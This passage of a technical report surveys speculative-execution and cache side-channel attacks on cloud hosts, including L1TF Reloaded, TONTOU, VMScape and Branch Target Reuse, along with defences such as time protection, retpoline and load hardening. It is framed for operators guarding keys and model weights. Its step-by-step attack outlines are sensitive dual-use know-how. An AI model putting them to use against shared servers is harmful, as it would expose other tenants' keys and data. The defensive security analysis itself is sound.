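Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) both used conditional flushing with core scheduling on their affected servers. As the table above shows, that combination leaves the host's data readable. Linux developers knew about the gap but described its practical exploitability as "debatable" in their documentation. A hypervisor normally handles data that an attacker would have little use for, such as records about the attacker's own virtual machine.

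The attack makes the hypervisor access more valuable data. An ordinary Spectre v1 attack needs two reads in the victim's code, one that fetches the secret and one that reveals it. Hertogh and colleagues needed only the first, and they call code that lacks the second a half-Spectre gadget. Developers had mostly left such code unchanged because it reveals nothing by itself. The team found a suitable gadget after a few hours of reading the source of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, in a function that any guest can call.

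1. One thread of the attacker's virtual machine trains the processor to expect the function's bounds check to pass, then sends a number that is out of range.
2. The hypervisor transiently reads the address the attacker chose, which brings that data into the core's L1 cache.
3. The attacker's second thread, on the same core, reads the data out of the cache with L1TF before a flush can remove it.

Core scheduling even helped, since it ensured that both of the attacker's threads ran on the same core.

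The attack leaked about one byte per second. Roughly 95% of bytes were correct on standard Linux and on AWS, but only about 50% on Google Cloud, where Google had added a defence it has not described. At that speed, reading all 825 GB of the Google server's memory would take about 26,000 years. The attackers avoided this by following pointers, which are memory addresses stored inside other data. They went from the hypervisor's records of their own virtual machine to its list of others, then to the victim's list of programs, and finally to the web server's private key. At intervals they checked that what they found made sense, and went back if it didn't. An operator who estimates the time to find a key by dividing the size of memory by the speed of the leak may therefore overestimate it by a factor of millions.

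Of 28 runs on Google Cloud, 25 recovered the whole key, in 14.2 hours on average. The times varied widely (the standard deviation was 16.2 hours) because about three quarters of the work was a search for one starting address, which could take half an hour or three days. The team then added virtual machines that put heavy loads on the caches, disk and network, and all ten further runs succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average. Neither provider's monitoring detected the attack during several months of work.

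The team attacked only its own virtual machines, on servers that no other customer used. Both providers confirmed that their shared servers run the same hardware and software, so the attack should work there too. But the team didn't test how hard it is to get onto the same server as a chosen victim, which a real attacker would have to do first. The attack leaks one byte per second, so it threatens keys and credentials far more than weights, because leaking a terabyte would take over 30,000 years.

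On AWS, the same attack revealed the presence of other virtual machines but none of their data. AWS keeps guests' memory out of its hypervisor's address space, so the attack could not make the hypervisor load it. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* puts more emphasis on never letting customers use the same core at the same time. That rule helps against many attacks, but it would not have stopped this one, because the attacker shared a core only with the hypervisor.

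In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi replied for AWS that customers' guest data was not at risk and that customers did not need to act. The research team's experiments were consistent with this as far as they went. However, the team found that one internal record about a victim was still mapped elsewhere in the AWS hypervisor. They did not search for others, and they urged Amazon to publish exactly what it unmaps. Amazon sponsored part of the research, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* (2025).

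Google accepted that the attack endangered its customers. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had applied new fixes, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud* reports a reward of $151,515, the highest tier of Google's cloud bug programme. Both providers patched the function in KVM. Google also deployed address space isolation, which normally runs the hypervisor without sensitive data mapped and switches to a full view of memory only when necessary.

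Address space isolation is much more important than Google's other change. Google had already tried to remove such gadgets from KVM in 2020, but programmers will keep adding new ones because a bounds check followed by an array read is so common. Unmapping guests' memory protects it whichever gadget the attacker finds, though somebody has to decide what counts as sensitive. Hertogh and colleagues note that shared input and output buffers are hard to unmap. An operator who loads weights or keys through the host should find out whether they pass through such buffers.

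L1TF affects Intel server processors up to the Skylake generation, and newer ones include the fix. Four of the 20 Intel-based machine types on Google Cloud, and four of the ten general-purpose types on AWS, may still run on affected chips. Researchers have since found other flaws that leak data from within a core, including one on Intel chips in 2023 and one on AMD chips in 2025.

### Time protection: what an operating system can clear or divide

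Meltdown, L1TF and MDS each needed their own fix, but ordinary timing leaks can come from any cache or predictor. In *Time Protection* (2018, revised 2019), Ge, Chothia and colleagues proposed that operating systems should prevent these leaks in general, just as they already keep programs out of each other's memory. They built their design into seL4, a very small operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it enforces its access rules.

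The design groups programs into domains that must not leak to each other, and sets five requirements for the kernel.

1. Clear the state inside a core whenever the core passes from one domain to another.
2. Give each domain its own copy of the kernel.
3. Access the little data that the kernels still share in the same way every time.
4. Make every switch between domains last equally long, however much there is to clear.
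5. Stop one domain's devices and timers from interrupting another domain's turn.

The second requirement is needed because the kernel is itself shared memory. Ge and colleagues first divided the caches between two programs but let them use one kernel. The sending program made different system calls, each of which left its own pattern of kernel code in the cache, and the receiving program could read 395 bits per second from those patterns. The channel closed when the researchers gave each program its own kernel.

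A cache must write changed data back to memory before discarding it, so a sender can lengthen the switch between domains by changing more data. The kernel hides this by waiting until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain.

Clearing a cache doesn't help when domains run on different cores and share the L3 cache. The kernel divides such a cache by page colouring, which relies on the fact that a page of memory can occupy only certain parts of the cache. Pages that compete for the same part have the same colour, and the number of colours is

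$$\text{colours} = \frac{S}{wP}$$

where $S$ is the size of the cache, $P$ the size of a page, and $w$ the number of places in which the cache can put any given line. If the kernel gives two domains pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out.

The Intel Haswell chip they used has a 256 KB L2 cache with eight places per line, so 4 KB pages come in eight colours. Its 32 KB L1 caches have only one colour each, so the kernel can't divide them and has to clear them instead. Dividing the L2 cache is also difficult for machine learning, because programs that use a lot of memory often run faster with 2 MB pages, and a page that large covers every colour of this cache.

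To measure what remained, Ge and colleagues estimated how much a receiver learns, on average, from each symbol a sender transmits. Random noise can push this estimate above zero even when nothing leaks, so they shuffled the measurements 100 times to destroy any real connection and calculated from the results how high noise alone could plausibly push it. They counted a channel as open only if its estimate exceeded that limit. These are the results for two programs taking turns on one Haswell core, in thousandths of a bit per symbol.

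| Where the trace is | No protection | Time protection | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Jump-target predictor | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The L2 cache still leaked after the kernel had divided it. Ge and colleagues suspect the data prefetcher, which uses earlier accesses to guess what data a program will need and fetches it in advance. Turning the prefetcher off cut the leak from 50.5 to 6.4 millibits per symbol, slightly above that test's noise limit of 4.1. With the prefetcher on, the L2 leak would carry about 25 bits per second if the sender could transmit a symbol every 2 milliseconds, as in the kernel experiment. That is enough to leak a 256-bit key in about ten seconds. The same tests on a small Arm processor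 found no channel that was clearly still open.

They also repeated a known attack in which a program on another core recovers an encryption key by watching the L3 cache. With page colouring, the attacker no longer saw any of the victim's activity.

The overhead was modest. Switching domains on the Haswell took 30 microseconds, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, whereas emptying every cache took 271 microseconds. In tests with an attacker constantly probing the caches, the worst slowdown was 5.5%, for a program confined to half the cache. Some programs ran faster than before because the attacker could no longer evict their data.

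Intel chips had an instruction that emptied the whole cache hierarchy but none for the L1 caches alone. To clear these, the kernel had to read through a buffer as large as the cache and make a chain of jumps through another. This works only if the cache replaces its lines in the expected order, which Intel does not document. As part of its response to L1TF, Intel later added a command to flush the L1 data cache, but it had not released the microcode for this machine and offered no equivalent for the L1 instruction cache. The L2 cache had no separate flush either, and the kernel could turn the prefetcher off but not reset it. The experimental instruction fence.t is one attempt to fill these gaps.

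The memory bus holds no data to clear, but its bandwidth is limited, so a sender can slow it down and a receiver on another core can notice. Intel's control over each core's share of bandwidth is too approximate to stop a deliberate sender. Ge and colleagues know of no practical side channel through the bus, so it matters mainly when malicious code inside the job tries to send data out. To prevent that, they let only one domain run at a time across all cores. They don't try to stop covert channels in public clouds, because a virtual machine there can send data over the network. An operator who has cut the weights off from the network can't rely on that reasoning, and should give the job the whole host while it handles the weights.

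These experiments are also far from a working cluster, because machine-learning servers run Linux, which shares much more data between programs than seL4 does. Ge and colleagues expect that dividing a larger kernel would take significantly more work, but see no fundamental obstacle. In 2018, they thought existing methods could not prove that a real system has no timing channels. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) reduces the problem to tracking which addresses the kernel touches, and gives a proof that holds under stated conditions. It also specifies what the hardware must guarantee, so the proof would not cover a processor with state that the kernel can't reset or divide.

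### The leaks sorted

| Leak | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Table lookup that depends on a secret | Software alone | The victim's programmers can change the access pattern |
| Spectre v1 | Software alone | The vulnerable branch is in the victim's code |
| Spectre v2 | Software with new microcode or instructions | Software needs a way to clear or restrict jump predictions |
| Meltdown | Software alone | The kernel can remove its memory from programs' page tables |
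| L1TF between programs under one kernel | Software alone | The kernel writes every page-table entry |
| L1TF between guests taking turns on a core | Software with new microcode or instructions | The hypervisor can flush the L1 data cache |
| L1TF or MDS between two threads of a core | Separation of tenants | Both use the core at once, so clearing comes too late |
| L1TF Reloaded | Software alone, for guest memory | The hypervisor can run without guests' memory mapped |
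| MDS between programs taking turns on a core | Software with new microcode or instructions | Microcode added a way to overwrite the buffers |
| Timing traces in L1 caches, TLB and predictors | Software with new microcode or instructions | The kernel can clear them, but older Intel chips lack some of the instructions |
| Timing through a shared L3 cache | Software alone | Page colouring divides the cache, if pages are small enough |
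| Timing through the kernel's code and data | Software alone | Each domain can have its own kernel |
| Prefetcher state | New silicon | The tested Intel chip had no way to reset it |
| Covert channel through the memory bus | Separation of tenants | Software cannot divide the bandwidth exactly |

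## Protecting branch prediction on the host processor

Vendors and Linux developers have been releasing fixes for Spectre v2 since 2018, and researchers have bypassed most of them. A tenant who can steer the kernel's jump predictions can read almost anything in the host's memory, including another tenant's decryption key or weights. KAISER doesn't prevent this, because the kernel itself reads the memory.

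### What the predictor remembers

Spectre v2 exploits indirect branches, which are jumps that, unlike direct branches, do not contain their destination. For example, the kernel uses an indirect branch to handle a read request, jumping to disk code for one file and to network code for another. A return is also indirect, since it goes back to whichever code made the call. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) describes the structures that Intel and AMD chips use to predict where indirect branches lead.

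- The branch target buffer (BTB) records where the processor has met branches and where they led.
- The branch history buffer (BHB) holds a compressed summary of the most recent branches and their destinations.
- The indirect branch predictor (IBP) uses that history to choose a destination for a branch that doesn't always go to the same place.
- The return stack buffer (RSB) predicts returns. Each call pushes the address of the instruction after it, and each return pops the latest address.

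A separate table predicts conditional branches, which are the concern of Spectre v1.

Branch predictors identify a branch by parts or hashes of its address and history, so two branches can collide by sharing an entry. A Spectre v2 attacker uses such a collision to send the victim to a disclosure gadget, which is code that reads a secret and leaves a trace of it in the cache. The attacker must also control some of the victim's registers, because they hold the address that the gadget reads.

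### When to clear it

Trujillo and Yan use "neutralization" for any measure that removes the influence of existing predictor state, by either clearing or isolating that state. They sort the defences by when this happens. Entry neutralization happens as the processor enters the kernel, while in-place neutralization happens immediately before each protected branch.

Clearing at entry takes one operation per system call, but the kernel may then run a lot of code before it reaches a vulnerable branch. Clearing in place shortens that gap to a few instructions but requires an operation at every protected branch.

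Processors also offer the indirect branch prediction barrier (IBPB), a command that should discard all predictions for indirect branches. It is slow, so by default operating systems use it only when switching between programs or between virtual machines.

### The software fixes, from retpoline to Safe RET

Retpoline is a compiler technique that replaces each indirect jump or call with a return. Just before the return, a call pushes the address of harmless code onto the return stack buffer (RSB), so the processor speculatively executes that code until it resolves the real destination. AMD first recommended a simpler measure, a barrier instruction before each indirect jump, but researchers showed that this was not enough, and AMD adopted retpoline too.

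Retpoline works only if the processor predicts returns from the RSB, and Retbleed exploits cases where it does not. On Intel chips, a long series of returns can empty the RSB, after which the processor uses its other predictors. On AMD chips, a colliding BTB entry can set the predicted target of a return. On Intel, call-depth tracking fixes this by refilling the RSB when it runs out. On AMD, jmp2ret replaces every return in the kernel with a jump to one shared return instruction, and the kernel cleans the BTB entry for that instruction whenever execution enters the kernel.

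Even with jmp2ret, the kernel still relied on the RSB, which an attacker could corrupt because AMD processors sometimes predict a branch where there is none. The processor checks the BTB before it has decoded the next instruction, so a planted entry can make it treat an ordinary addition as a call. Inception plants a series of these imaginary calls, each of which pushes an address of the attacker's choice onto the RSB. The kernel's next real return then goes to that address. The attacker can trigger this at almost any point in the kernel's code, long after the cleaning at entry.

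AMD replaced jmp2ret with Safe RET, which cleans the RSB right before the return. Every kernel return now goes through a short shared routine.

1. A call pushes a harmless address onto the RSB.
2. An adjustment removes the same address from the program's own stack, so that the real return address is on top again.
3. The return executes. The processor guesses the harmless address, discovers the mistake and continues at the real destination.

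On entry, the kernel also removes any BTB entries an attacker may have planted for the routine's own instructions. On a Zen 2 chip, the remaining gap is the last two instructions, which take up six bytes. Safe RET is secure only if nothing else runs in that gap.

### The hardware fixes

Retpoline is inefficient, so vendors replaced it with isolation built into the processor. Intel's version is enhanced Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (eIBRS), AMD's is AutoIBRS and Arm's is CSV2. All three should prevent the processor from using branch targets learned in a less privileged mode to predict branches in a more privileged one.

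Barberis, Frigo and colleagues, in *Branch History Injection* (2022), found design flaws in Intel's and Arm's versions. The chips separated the kernel's stored branch targets from those of ordinary programs, but both still shared the branch history. An attacker could run a chosen pattern of branches before entering the kernel and so influence which stored target the kernel's next indirect branch would use. Experts at first thought the attack needed eBPF, a Linux facility that runs user-supplied programs inside the kernel, so Linux closed eBPF to unprivileged users. A later attack, InSpectre Gadget, worked with code already in the kernel. On older Intel chips, Linux now overwrites the branch history on entry to the kernel. Newer chips have a setting, BHI_DIS_S, that isolates the history, and the latest have similar protection permanently on, under the name BHI_NO.

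*Training Solo* (Wiebing and Giuffrida, 2025) argues that even perfect isolation between programs and the kernel is insufficient, because an attacker can make the kernel mistrain its own branch prediction. The attacker's system calls make the kernel execute one branch, which leaves an entry in the branch predictor that causes the processor to mispredict another kernel branch. Isolation between domains does not prevent this because both branches belong to the same domain.

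One exploit used seccomp filters, small programs that Linux runs inside the kernel to decide which system calls a process may make. A process can install filters for itself, and the jumps inside a filter produce a branch history that the attacker controls. This exploit read kernel memory at 1.7 KB per second on Lunar Lake, an Intel chip with BHI_NO. A faster exploit reached 17 KB per second on Intel's 10th- and 11th-generation processors by using Indirect Target Selection (ITS), a flaw that lets a direct branch set the predicted target of an indirect one. Pairs of indirect branches whose addresses collide are scarce, but the researchers still counted 898 potentially exploitable gadgets.

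The slower exploit, on Lunar Lake, is better evidence for the paper's argument because it works even when the isolation is not faulty. The ITS exploit relies on a hardware fault that Intel could repair. Both exploits use filters, which give an attacker unusual influence over what the kernel executes. A kernel without filters would be harder to attack, though the paper presents evidence that ITS can be exploited without them too.

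Because of ITS, IBPB also failed to discard the entries left by direct branches, so old attacks between programs and between virtual machines worked again. On 10th-generation chips, ITS also let a guest read the hypervisor's memory at 8.5 KB per second. A separate flaw let predictions survive IBPB on chips with Intel's Lion Cove core, including Lunar Lake. Intel fixed IBPB for both flaws with new microcode, according to *Training Solo*, the project page of VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the work.

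Branch Privilege Injection, from ETH Zurich, broke eIBRS in another way. The isolation depends on the hardware labeling each prediction with the correct privilege level. Intel's predictor records branches with a slight delay, and if a program enters the kernel during that delay, the processor can label the program's branch as the kernel's.

The barrier, IBPB, had failed once before. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes an attack by one program on another on Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores, where faulty microcode caused IBPB to leave some return predictions in place. Intel again issued an update.

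### VMScape: from a guest to the host's own programs

A virtual machine on Linux usually depends on both KVM, which runs inside the host's kernel, and QEMU, an ordinary program that emulates devices such as disks and network cards. When a guest uses an emulated disk, the processor switches from the guest to KVM, which may pass the request to QEMU.

Vendors had protected the host's kernel against branch predictions trained by a guest, but had only partly protected QEMU. In September 2025, ETH Zurich researchers exploited this gap with VMScape, an attack from inside an ordinary virtual machine. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports that the attack reads QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on an unmodified hypervisor. It lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake as affected. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* says the attack can expose cryptographic keys.

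The VMScape attack is realistic in a cloud because the attacker only has to rent a virtual machine. Kaspersky points out that some earlier research on virtual machines assumed the attacker had already put malicious software on the host, which would mean the host was already compromised. A VMScape attacker's gain depends on the data in QEMU's memory. If QEMU decrypts the guest's disk, for example, its memory contains the key. An operator can limit the damage by keeping such keys out of the QEMU process.

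Linux now issues an IBPB after the processor leaves a guest and before it returns to QEMU. Linux Adictos puts the typical overhead at about 1%. Many exits from a guest never reach QEMU, which probably helps keep the overhead low.

Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing mitigations can address the attack. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) adds that Intel engineers worked with Linux developers to apply them to programs like QEMU. The fix requires no new hardware, but operators have to install the patch.

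VMScape also shows the limits of AMD's hardware fix, AutoIBRS. Wiebing and Giuffrida found that AutoIBRS stops Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips from speculatively executing the predicted targets of indirect branches in the kernel, so they left those chips out of their attacks. VMScape affects both generations because it targets QEMU, which runs outside the kernel.

### TONTOU: an interrupt in the gap

A TONTOU ("time of neutralization to time of use") attack poisons the predictor again after a defence has cleared it and before the protected branch uses it. Trujillo and Yan do this with an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor suspend its current work and run a kernel handler. Linux lets unprivileged programs set very precise timers, which can raise an interrupt while the kernel is running a system call. The usual view was that such interrupts only add noise, because an attacker cannot change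 the kernel's handler.

An unprivileged program can run the full attack on a Linux machine with the default defences on. The attack works on AMD's Zen 2 processors, where it makes the earlier Inception attack possible again.

1. The attacker plants BTB entries that will make the processor see imaginary calls inside the interrupt handler.
2. The attacker sets a timer and asks the kernel to write some data.
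3. When the kernel is about to return from a function, Safe RET puts a harmless address on the RSB.
4. The timer fires before the return executes. The handler runs, and the imaginary calls fill the RSB with the attacker's address.
5. The handler ends, the kernel executes its return, and the processor follows the poisoned guess to a disclosure gadget.

The gap is only two instructions long, but an attacker can make it easier to hit by running a second thread on the same core. The thread repeatedly evicts Safe RET's code from the L1 and L2 caches, so the processor has to wait for the code and the gap lasts longer. With this method, an interrupt landed in the gap with the attacker's values in the right registers about 2% of the time, and the attacker loses very little when an attempt misses.

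Linux places its kernel at a random location in memory. The attack found that location in all ten attempts, taking a median of about nine minutes, and then read test data at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. Trujillo and Yan reached that speed by using all eight of the machine's cores in parallel, which a tenant with only a few cores could not do.

In a further test they looked for `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds Linux's password hashes. They found it in five of ten attempts, and a run took 18 minutes on average. The machine had 16 GB of memory, and the attackers could claim over 10 GB of it for themselves and skip that part in the search. They also knew that the file began with the word "root" at the start of a 4 KB page, so they could test each page with a single guess. Reading four bytes from every remaining page instead, at 5.47 bytes per second, would have taken nearly two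 weeks. The search would take longer on a server with a terabyte of memory. A random key has no known first word to search for, so an attacker would have to find it by following pointers, as in L1TF Reloaded.

The researchers did not demonstrate a full attack on the other chips they tested. On Intel's Cascade Lake and Arrow Lake, interrupts caused wrong guesses in 0.037% and 0.22% of attempts, despite the defences for branch history. Those tests used the researchers' own kernel module, with a deliberately long gap. AMD's Zen 4 produced no wrong guesses, because Inception does not reach the top entry of the chip's RSB in the tested conditions. The researchers think a suitable instruction in the interrupt handler could change that.

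The Arrow Lake result also shows that two chips can implement a defence of the same name differently. With BHI_DIS_S active, the attack still caused branch mispredictions on Arrow Lake but caused none on the older Raptor Lake.

AMD told the researchers it planned a kernel patch. Intel paid them a bonus but said no further mitigation was required, since practical exploitability "depends on many factors". Intel's August notice, *TONTOU* (2026), says that existing guidance covers the behaviour and that Intel has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance never mentions interrupts and that Linux's default settings do not stop the technique. Arm classified the technique as "passive leakage", which Arm does not actively protect against.

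A repair looks manageable on AMD chips. The kernel could refill the RSB just before it returns from an interrupt, or go back and repeat the cleaning step. On older Intel chips, clearing the branch history again would probably help the attacker, because the history would then be identical after every interrupt, making the collision easier to reproduce. Newer Intel chips have an Indirect Branch History Fence instruction, which should work according to its description. Blocking interrupts throughout the kernel would make the system unresponsive.

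### Branch Target Reuse: predictions that outlive the code

Some software generates machine code while it runs, using a just-in-time (JIT) compiler. Web browsers do this for JavaScript, and the Linux kernel does it for seccomp filters, which it compiles from a simple language called classic BPF. After the kernel removes a filter, it can place another at the same address. The processor eventually executes the new code correctly, but it may keep a jump prediction it learned from the old code.

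VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (September 2026) describes how to exploit this. The attacker installs a filter and runs it, so that the processor records where the filter starts. The attacker then replaces it with one that overlaps the same memory but starts elsewhere. On the next jump, the processor speculatively executes from the old starting point, which now lies inside the new filter. Machine code can decode into different instructions if execution begins partway through an instruction, so the attacker can hide a disclosure gadget in the filter's constants.

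The team built two complete exploits against Linux on recent Intel chips. Their demonstration searches the kernel's list of running programs for `su`, the command for switching users, and reads the administrator's password hash from its memory. Linux can optionally disguise constants in filters, but the team bypassed this defence by hiding the instructions in jump distances. Disabling unprivileged eBPF does not help either, as Linuxiac notes, because Linux still needs classic BPF for seccomp, which Docker and Chrome use. A cluster that separates tenants with containers is therefore exposed if its kernel lacks the fix.

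Published figures for the attack's speed differ by a factor of about 700. VUSec gives 8 bytes per second for the end-to-end exploit. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives an "expected leakage rate" of 5.7 KB per second on Raptor Cove and 5.4 KB per second on Lion Cove, but doesn't explain what that rate includes. IlSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux* reports that recovering the hash took an average of three minutes on Raptor Cove and five on Lion Cove. At 8 bytes per second, the exploit could read about 180 pointers in three minutes, which fits VUSec's description of a short search. The lower figure is the better one for the demonstrated attack, but it may not be an upper limit.

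VUSec also tested two other JIT compilers. In Firefox's engine, old predictions survived on Intel chips, and the team estimated that an attack could leak tens of bytes per second, though it did not build a full browser exploit. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running several programming languages, the attack could jump past an instruction that keeps untrusted code inside its sandbox. But GraalVM's own compilation and memory clean-up erased the predictions before the team could use them. The team thinks better timing might overcome this.

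Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that all the Intel, AMD and Arm processors VUSec evaluated were affected. They share the underlying behaviour, but the complete exploits work only on Intel. The hardware vendors replied that software should use existing mechanisms such as the indirect branch predictor barrier (IBPB). Linux now issues this barrier on all cores when a new filter reuses memory from an old one, and tries to avoid such reuse because the barrier is slow. Very large programs are exempt, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-64508*, the public record of the flaw, explains that the filters available to unprivileged users are too small to qualify.

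The Linux fix arrived in July, two months before publication. Gupta (2026) announced versions for kernels as old as 6.1 in *Backports available*. Oracle chose to randomise where GraalVM places its code. Mozilla considered using the barrier in Firefox but prioritised separating websites into different processes.

### Where the repairs failed

| Defence | Layer | What it depended on | What broke it |
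|---|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | Compiler | Returns take their guesses from the RSB | Retbleed |
| jmp2ret | Kernel | The RSB holds only addresses from real calls | Inception |
| Safe RET | Kernel | Nothing runs between the cleaning and the return | TONTOU, on Zen 2 |
| eIBRS | Silicon | Separating the targets is enough | Branch History Injection |
| eIBRS | Silicon | Each prediction carries the right privilege label | Branch Privilege Injection |
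| eIBRS with BHI_NO | Silicon | The kernel does not mistrain itself | Training Solo |
| IBPB | Microcode and silicon | The barrier removes every usable prediction | Wikner's attack; ITS |
| Isolation of guests from the host | Silicon and kernel | Protecting the host's kernel is enough | VMScape |

Hardware fixes have failed about as often as software ones, so buying a newer processor does not guarantee protection. Software often supplied the next repair, even for hardware faults. An operator therefore has to keep both the kernel and the microcode up to date, because a host that has missed either kind of update may be open to an attack that others consider fixed.

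The defences that stopped prediction in the kernel entirely did better against Training Solo. Wiebing and Giuffrida excluded AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5, as well as Intel's Coffee Lake, which does not predict indirect branches in the kernel under its default settings. Some newer Intel chips have a setting, IPRED_DIS_S, that disables indirect prediction, but it is off by default. It could suit a host that handles weights, if the operator first measures how much it slows the job.

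Vendors have good reasons to say that these attacks are hard to carry out. They all require the attacker to be running code on the host already. On Intel chips, a TONTOU attacker also needs a disclosure gadget at a place the kernel legitimately jumps to, and control of the right registers at that point. The attack on Zen 2 used every core and most of the memory, and still missed its target file half the time. Slowing down every customer's machine to prevent these attacks would hurt most customers more than it helped them.

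The argument is weaker for a shared cluster, where tenants can run code on the host by design and a job can run for weeks. Attacks also tend to get easier once someone works on them, as when InSpectre Gadget removed the need for eBPF. The fact that Intel has seen no real attack is not very reassuring, because two large cloud providers failed to notice months of L1TF Reloaded experiments on their own servers.

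## Hardening the program itself

Spectre v1 exploits conditional branches, so the defences for jump targets and returns do not stop it. Processor makers have mostly left this leak to software. Mcilroy and colleagues note that Intel itself recommended adding a barrier instruction to the program. According to *Serberus* (Mosier, Nemati and colleagues, 2024), this is because microcode or modest hardware changes can repair most Meltdown-type leaks, but the hardware designs that researchers have proposed against Spectre are too complex for vendors to adopt. Spectre v1 therefore shows that software can fix a speculative leak without new hardware, though the fixes often slow programs considerably.

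### Three ways to protect a bounds check

The service with the 16-item array from the first section might contain these lines, where a client chooses `i`:

```c
if (i < length) {
    x = items[i];
    y = table[x * 64];
}
```

If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass, the second line transiently reads a secret into `x` and the third reveals it through the cache. *SoK*, by Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues, points out that replacing the third line's array read with a `switch` on `x` would also leak the secret, because the cases take different times and load different instructions. A tool that searches only for two array reads in a row will miss such code.

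**A fence after the branch** makes the processor finish earlier instructions before it starts later ones. On Intel chips the instruction is LFENCE. If it comes just before the first read, the processor has to work out whether `i` is below `length` before it touches the array. On AMD chips, LFENCE works this way only after the operating system switches the behaviour on.

A programmer can add fences by hand to the few checks that handle outside input. This slows the program little, but it works only if the programmer finds all of those checks. A compiler can instead add a fence after every conditional branch, which protects every check but loses most of the benefit of speculation. Carruth's *Speculative Load Hardening* reports that this cut the number of requests per second by 62% on a large Google server program. The operator would need about 2.6 times as many machines for the same traffic.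 Microsoft's compiler added fences only where its analysis found a risk, but Carruth found that it caught little beyond code that closely resembled the first published attacks.

**Index masking** uses arithmetic, added by the compiler or programmer, to force an array index back into range. Without using a branch, the program computes a mask that is all ones if `i` is below `length` and zero otherwise, then ANDs it with `i`. An in-range index of 5 stays 5, but an out-of-range index of 5,000 becomes 0, even if the processor has guessed wrongly. The read has to wait for the mask, but unrelated work can continue. Masking protects only array indexes, so it doesn't help when, for example, a wrong guess about an object's type makes the program treat a number supplied by the attacker as an address.

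**Speculative load hardening.** Carruth's technique, which is available in the LLVM compiler, extends masking to the whole program.

1. The program keeps a marker in a register, which starts at zero.
2. After each conditional branch, an extra instruction tests the condition again. If the processor is on the wrong path, the instruction sets the marker to all ones. This instruction is a conditional move, which x86 processors do not predict.
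3. The program combines the marker with the address of each read, or with the value that the read returns. On the right path this changes nothing. On the wrong path, the address becomes unusable or the value turns into all ones.

The marker stays set even when later guesses are correct, and the program passes it to other functions in the top bits of the stack pointer. The method keeps the secret from reaching the cache channel rather than closing the channel, so it works equally well if the attacker measures something other than the cache.

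Hardening reduced the Google server's throughput by 29%, and Carruth expected most large applications to lose 30% or less. To keep the loss that low, the compiler does not harden reads at fixed positions, such as local and global variables, so programmers have to store secrets elsewhere. The operating system should also keep the lowest 2 GB of the address space empty, because a hardened address can still point there. Hardening does not protect a secret that the program has already loaded legitimately into a register.

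Having to recompile is a bigger obstacle for many machine-learning servers, because they rely on vendor libraries that come without source code. An operator could start with the program that parses outside requests, and run it in a separate process from the one that holds keys or weights. If the server spends most of its time waiting for GPUs, a slower parser may barely affect it.

### Janus and the price of a compiler defence

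Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, report much lower overhead on Arm processors. Janus uses pointer authentication, a hardware feature that attaches a cryptographic signature to a pointer and checks it before use. The signature also depends on a number called the modifier, which Janus computes from the true result of a branch. On a wrongly predicted path the modifier is wrong, so the check fails and the processor abandons the path before it reaches any code that would leak data.

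Janus added an average of 3.85% to the running time of the integer programs in SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of benchmarks. This includes the overhead of its defense against attackers who overwrite pointers. The instructions that guard against speculative attacks added 0.58% on their own. The web server Nginx lost between 0.13% and 2.97% of its throughput, and the database SQLite took 7.80% longer. Test attacks using Spectre v1, Spectre v2 and a variant based on returns all worked without Janus and failed with it.

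These results suggest that Janus adds about a tenth of the overhead of load hardening, but the comparison overstates its advantage because load hardening covers reads throughout a program, while Janus protects only the branches that its analysis links to outside input. The prototype follows such input through only one level of function calls, and a more thorough analysis would probably select more branches and add more overhead. Ouyang and colleagues tested Janus on only one development board, and it relies on a side effect of failed signature checks that other chips may not share. They say the design would carry over to x86 but have not built that version. Janus also does not address speculation about data, which was the hardest problem for Google.

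### What Google tried in V8

V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Google's engineers controlled its compiler, so they could change the machine code of every script without asking anyone to recompile. They measured their defences with Octane, a JavaScript benchmark.

| Defence in V8 | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Fence at every branch | 2.8 times |
| Retpoline at every indirect jump | 1.52 times |
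| Array index masking | 10% |
| A marker on all reads, similar to load hardening | 19% |
| Masking of indirect branches, with V8's optimising compiler off | 12% |

Chrome shipped some of these defences in versions 64 to 67, along with coarser timers. The masking defences were fragile because a mask changes nothing on the correct execution path, so a compiler can treat it as redundant. One V8 engineer added an optimisation that accidentally removed the masks. Anyone who relies on a compiler defence should therefore check the compiled machine code as well as the source.

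McIlroy and colleagues found no way to stop Spectre v4. A processor may read from memory before an earlier write to the same address has finished, and so transiently use the old value. That value might be a number the attacker supplied, which the program then treats as an address. No branch is involved, so a mask has no condition to test. Fixing even one part of the problem would have required redesigning the back end of V8's compiler, which might have taken years. Intel and AMD offer a setting that prevents this kind of speculation, but the setting is off by default.

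V8 was also only part of the browser, and the same defences would have had to go into millions of lines of C++, so Chrome moved to process isolation instead. Masking can still protect a particular bounds check in a program that accepts data but not code from outside, because an attacker who can only send data has far fewer options than one who can keep trying new variations of a script. An operator who lets customers run their own scripts inside a serving process has the same problem as Google and should also separate those customers into different processes.

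### Cloudflare Workers: many tenants in one process

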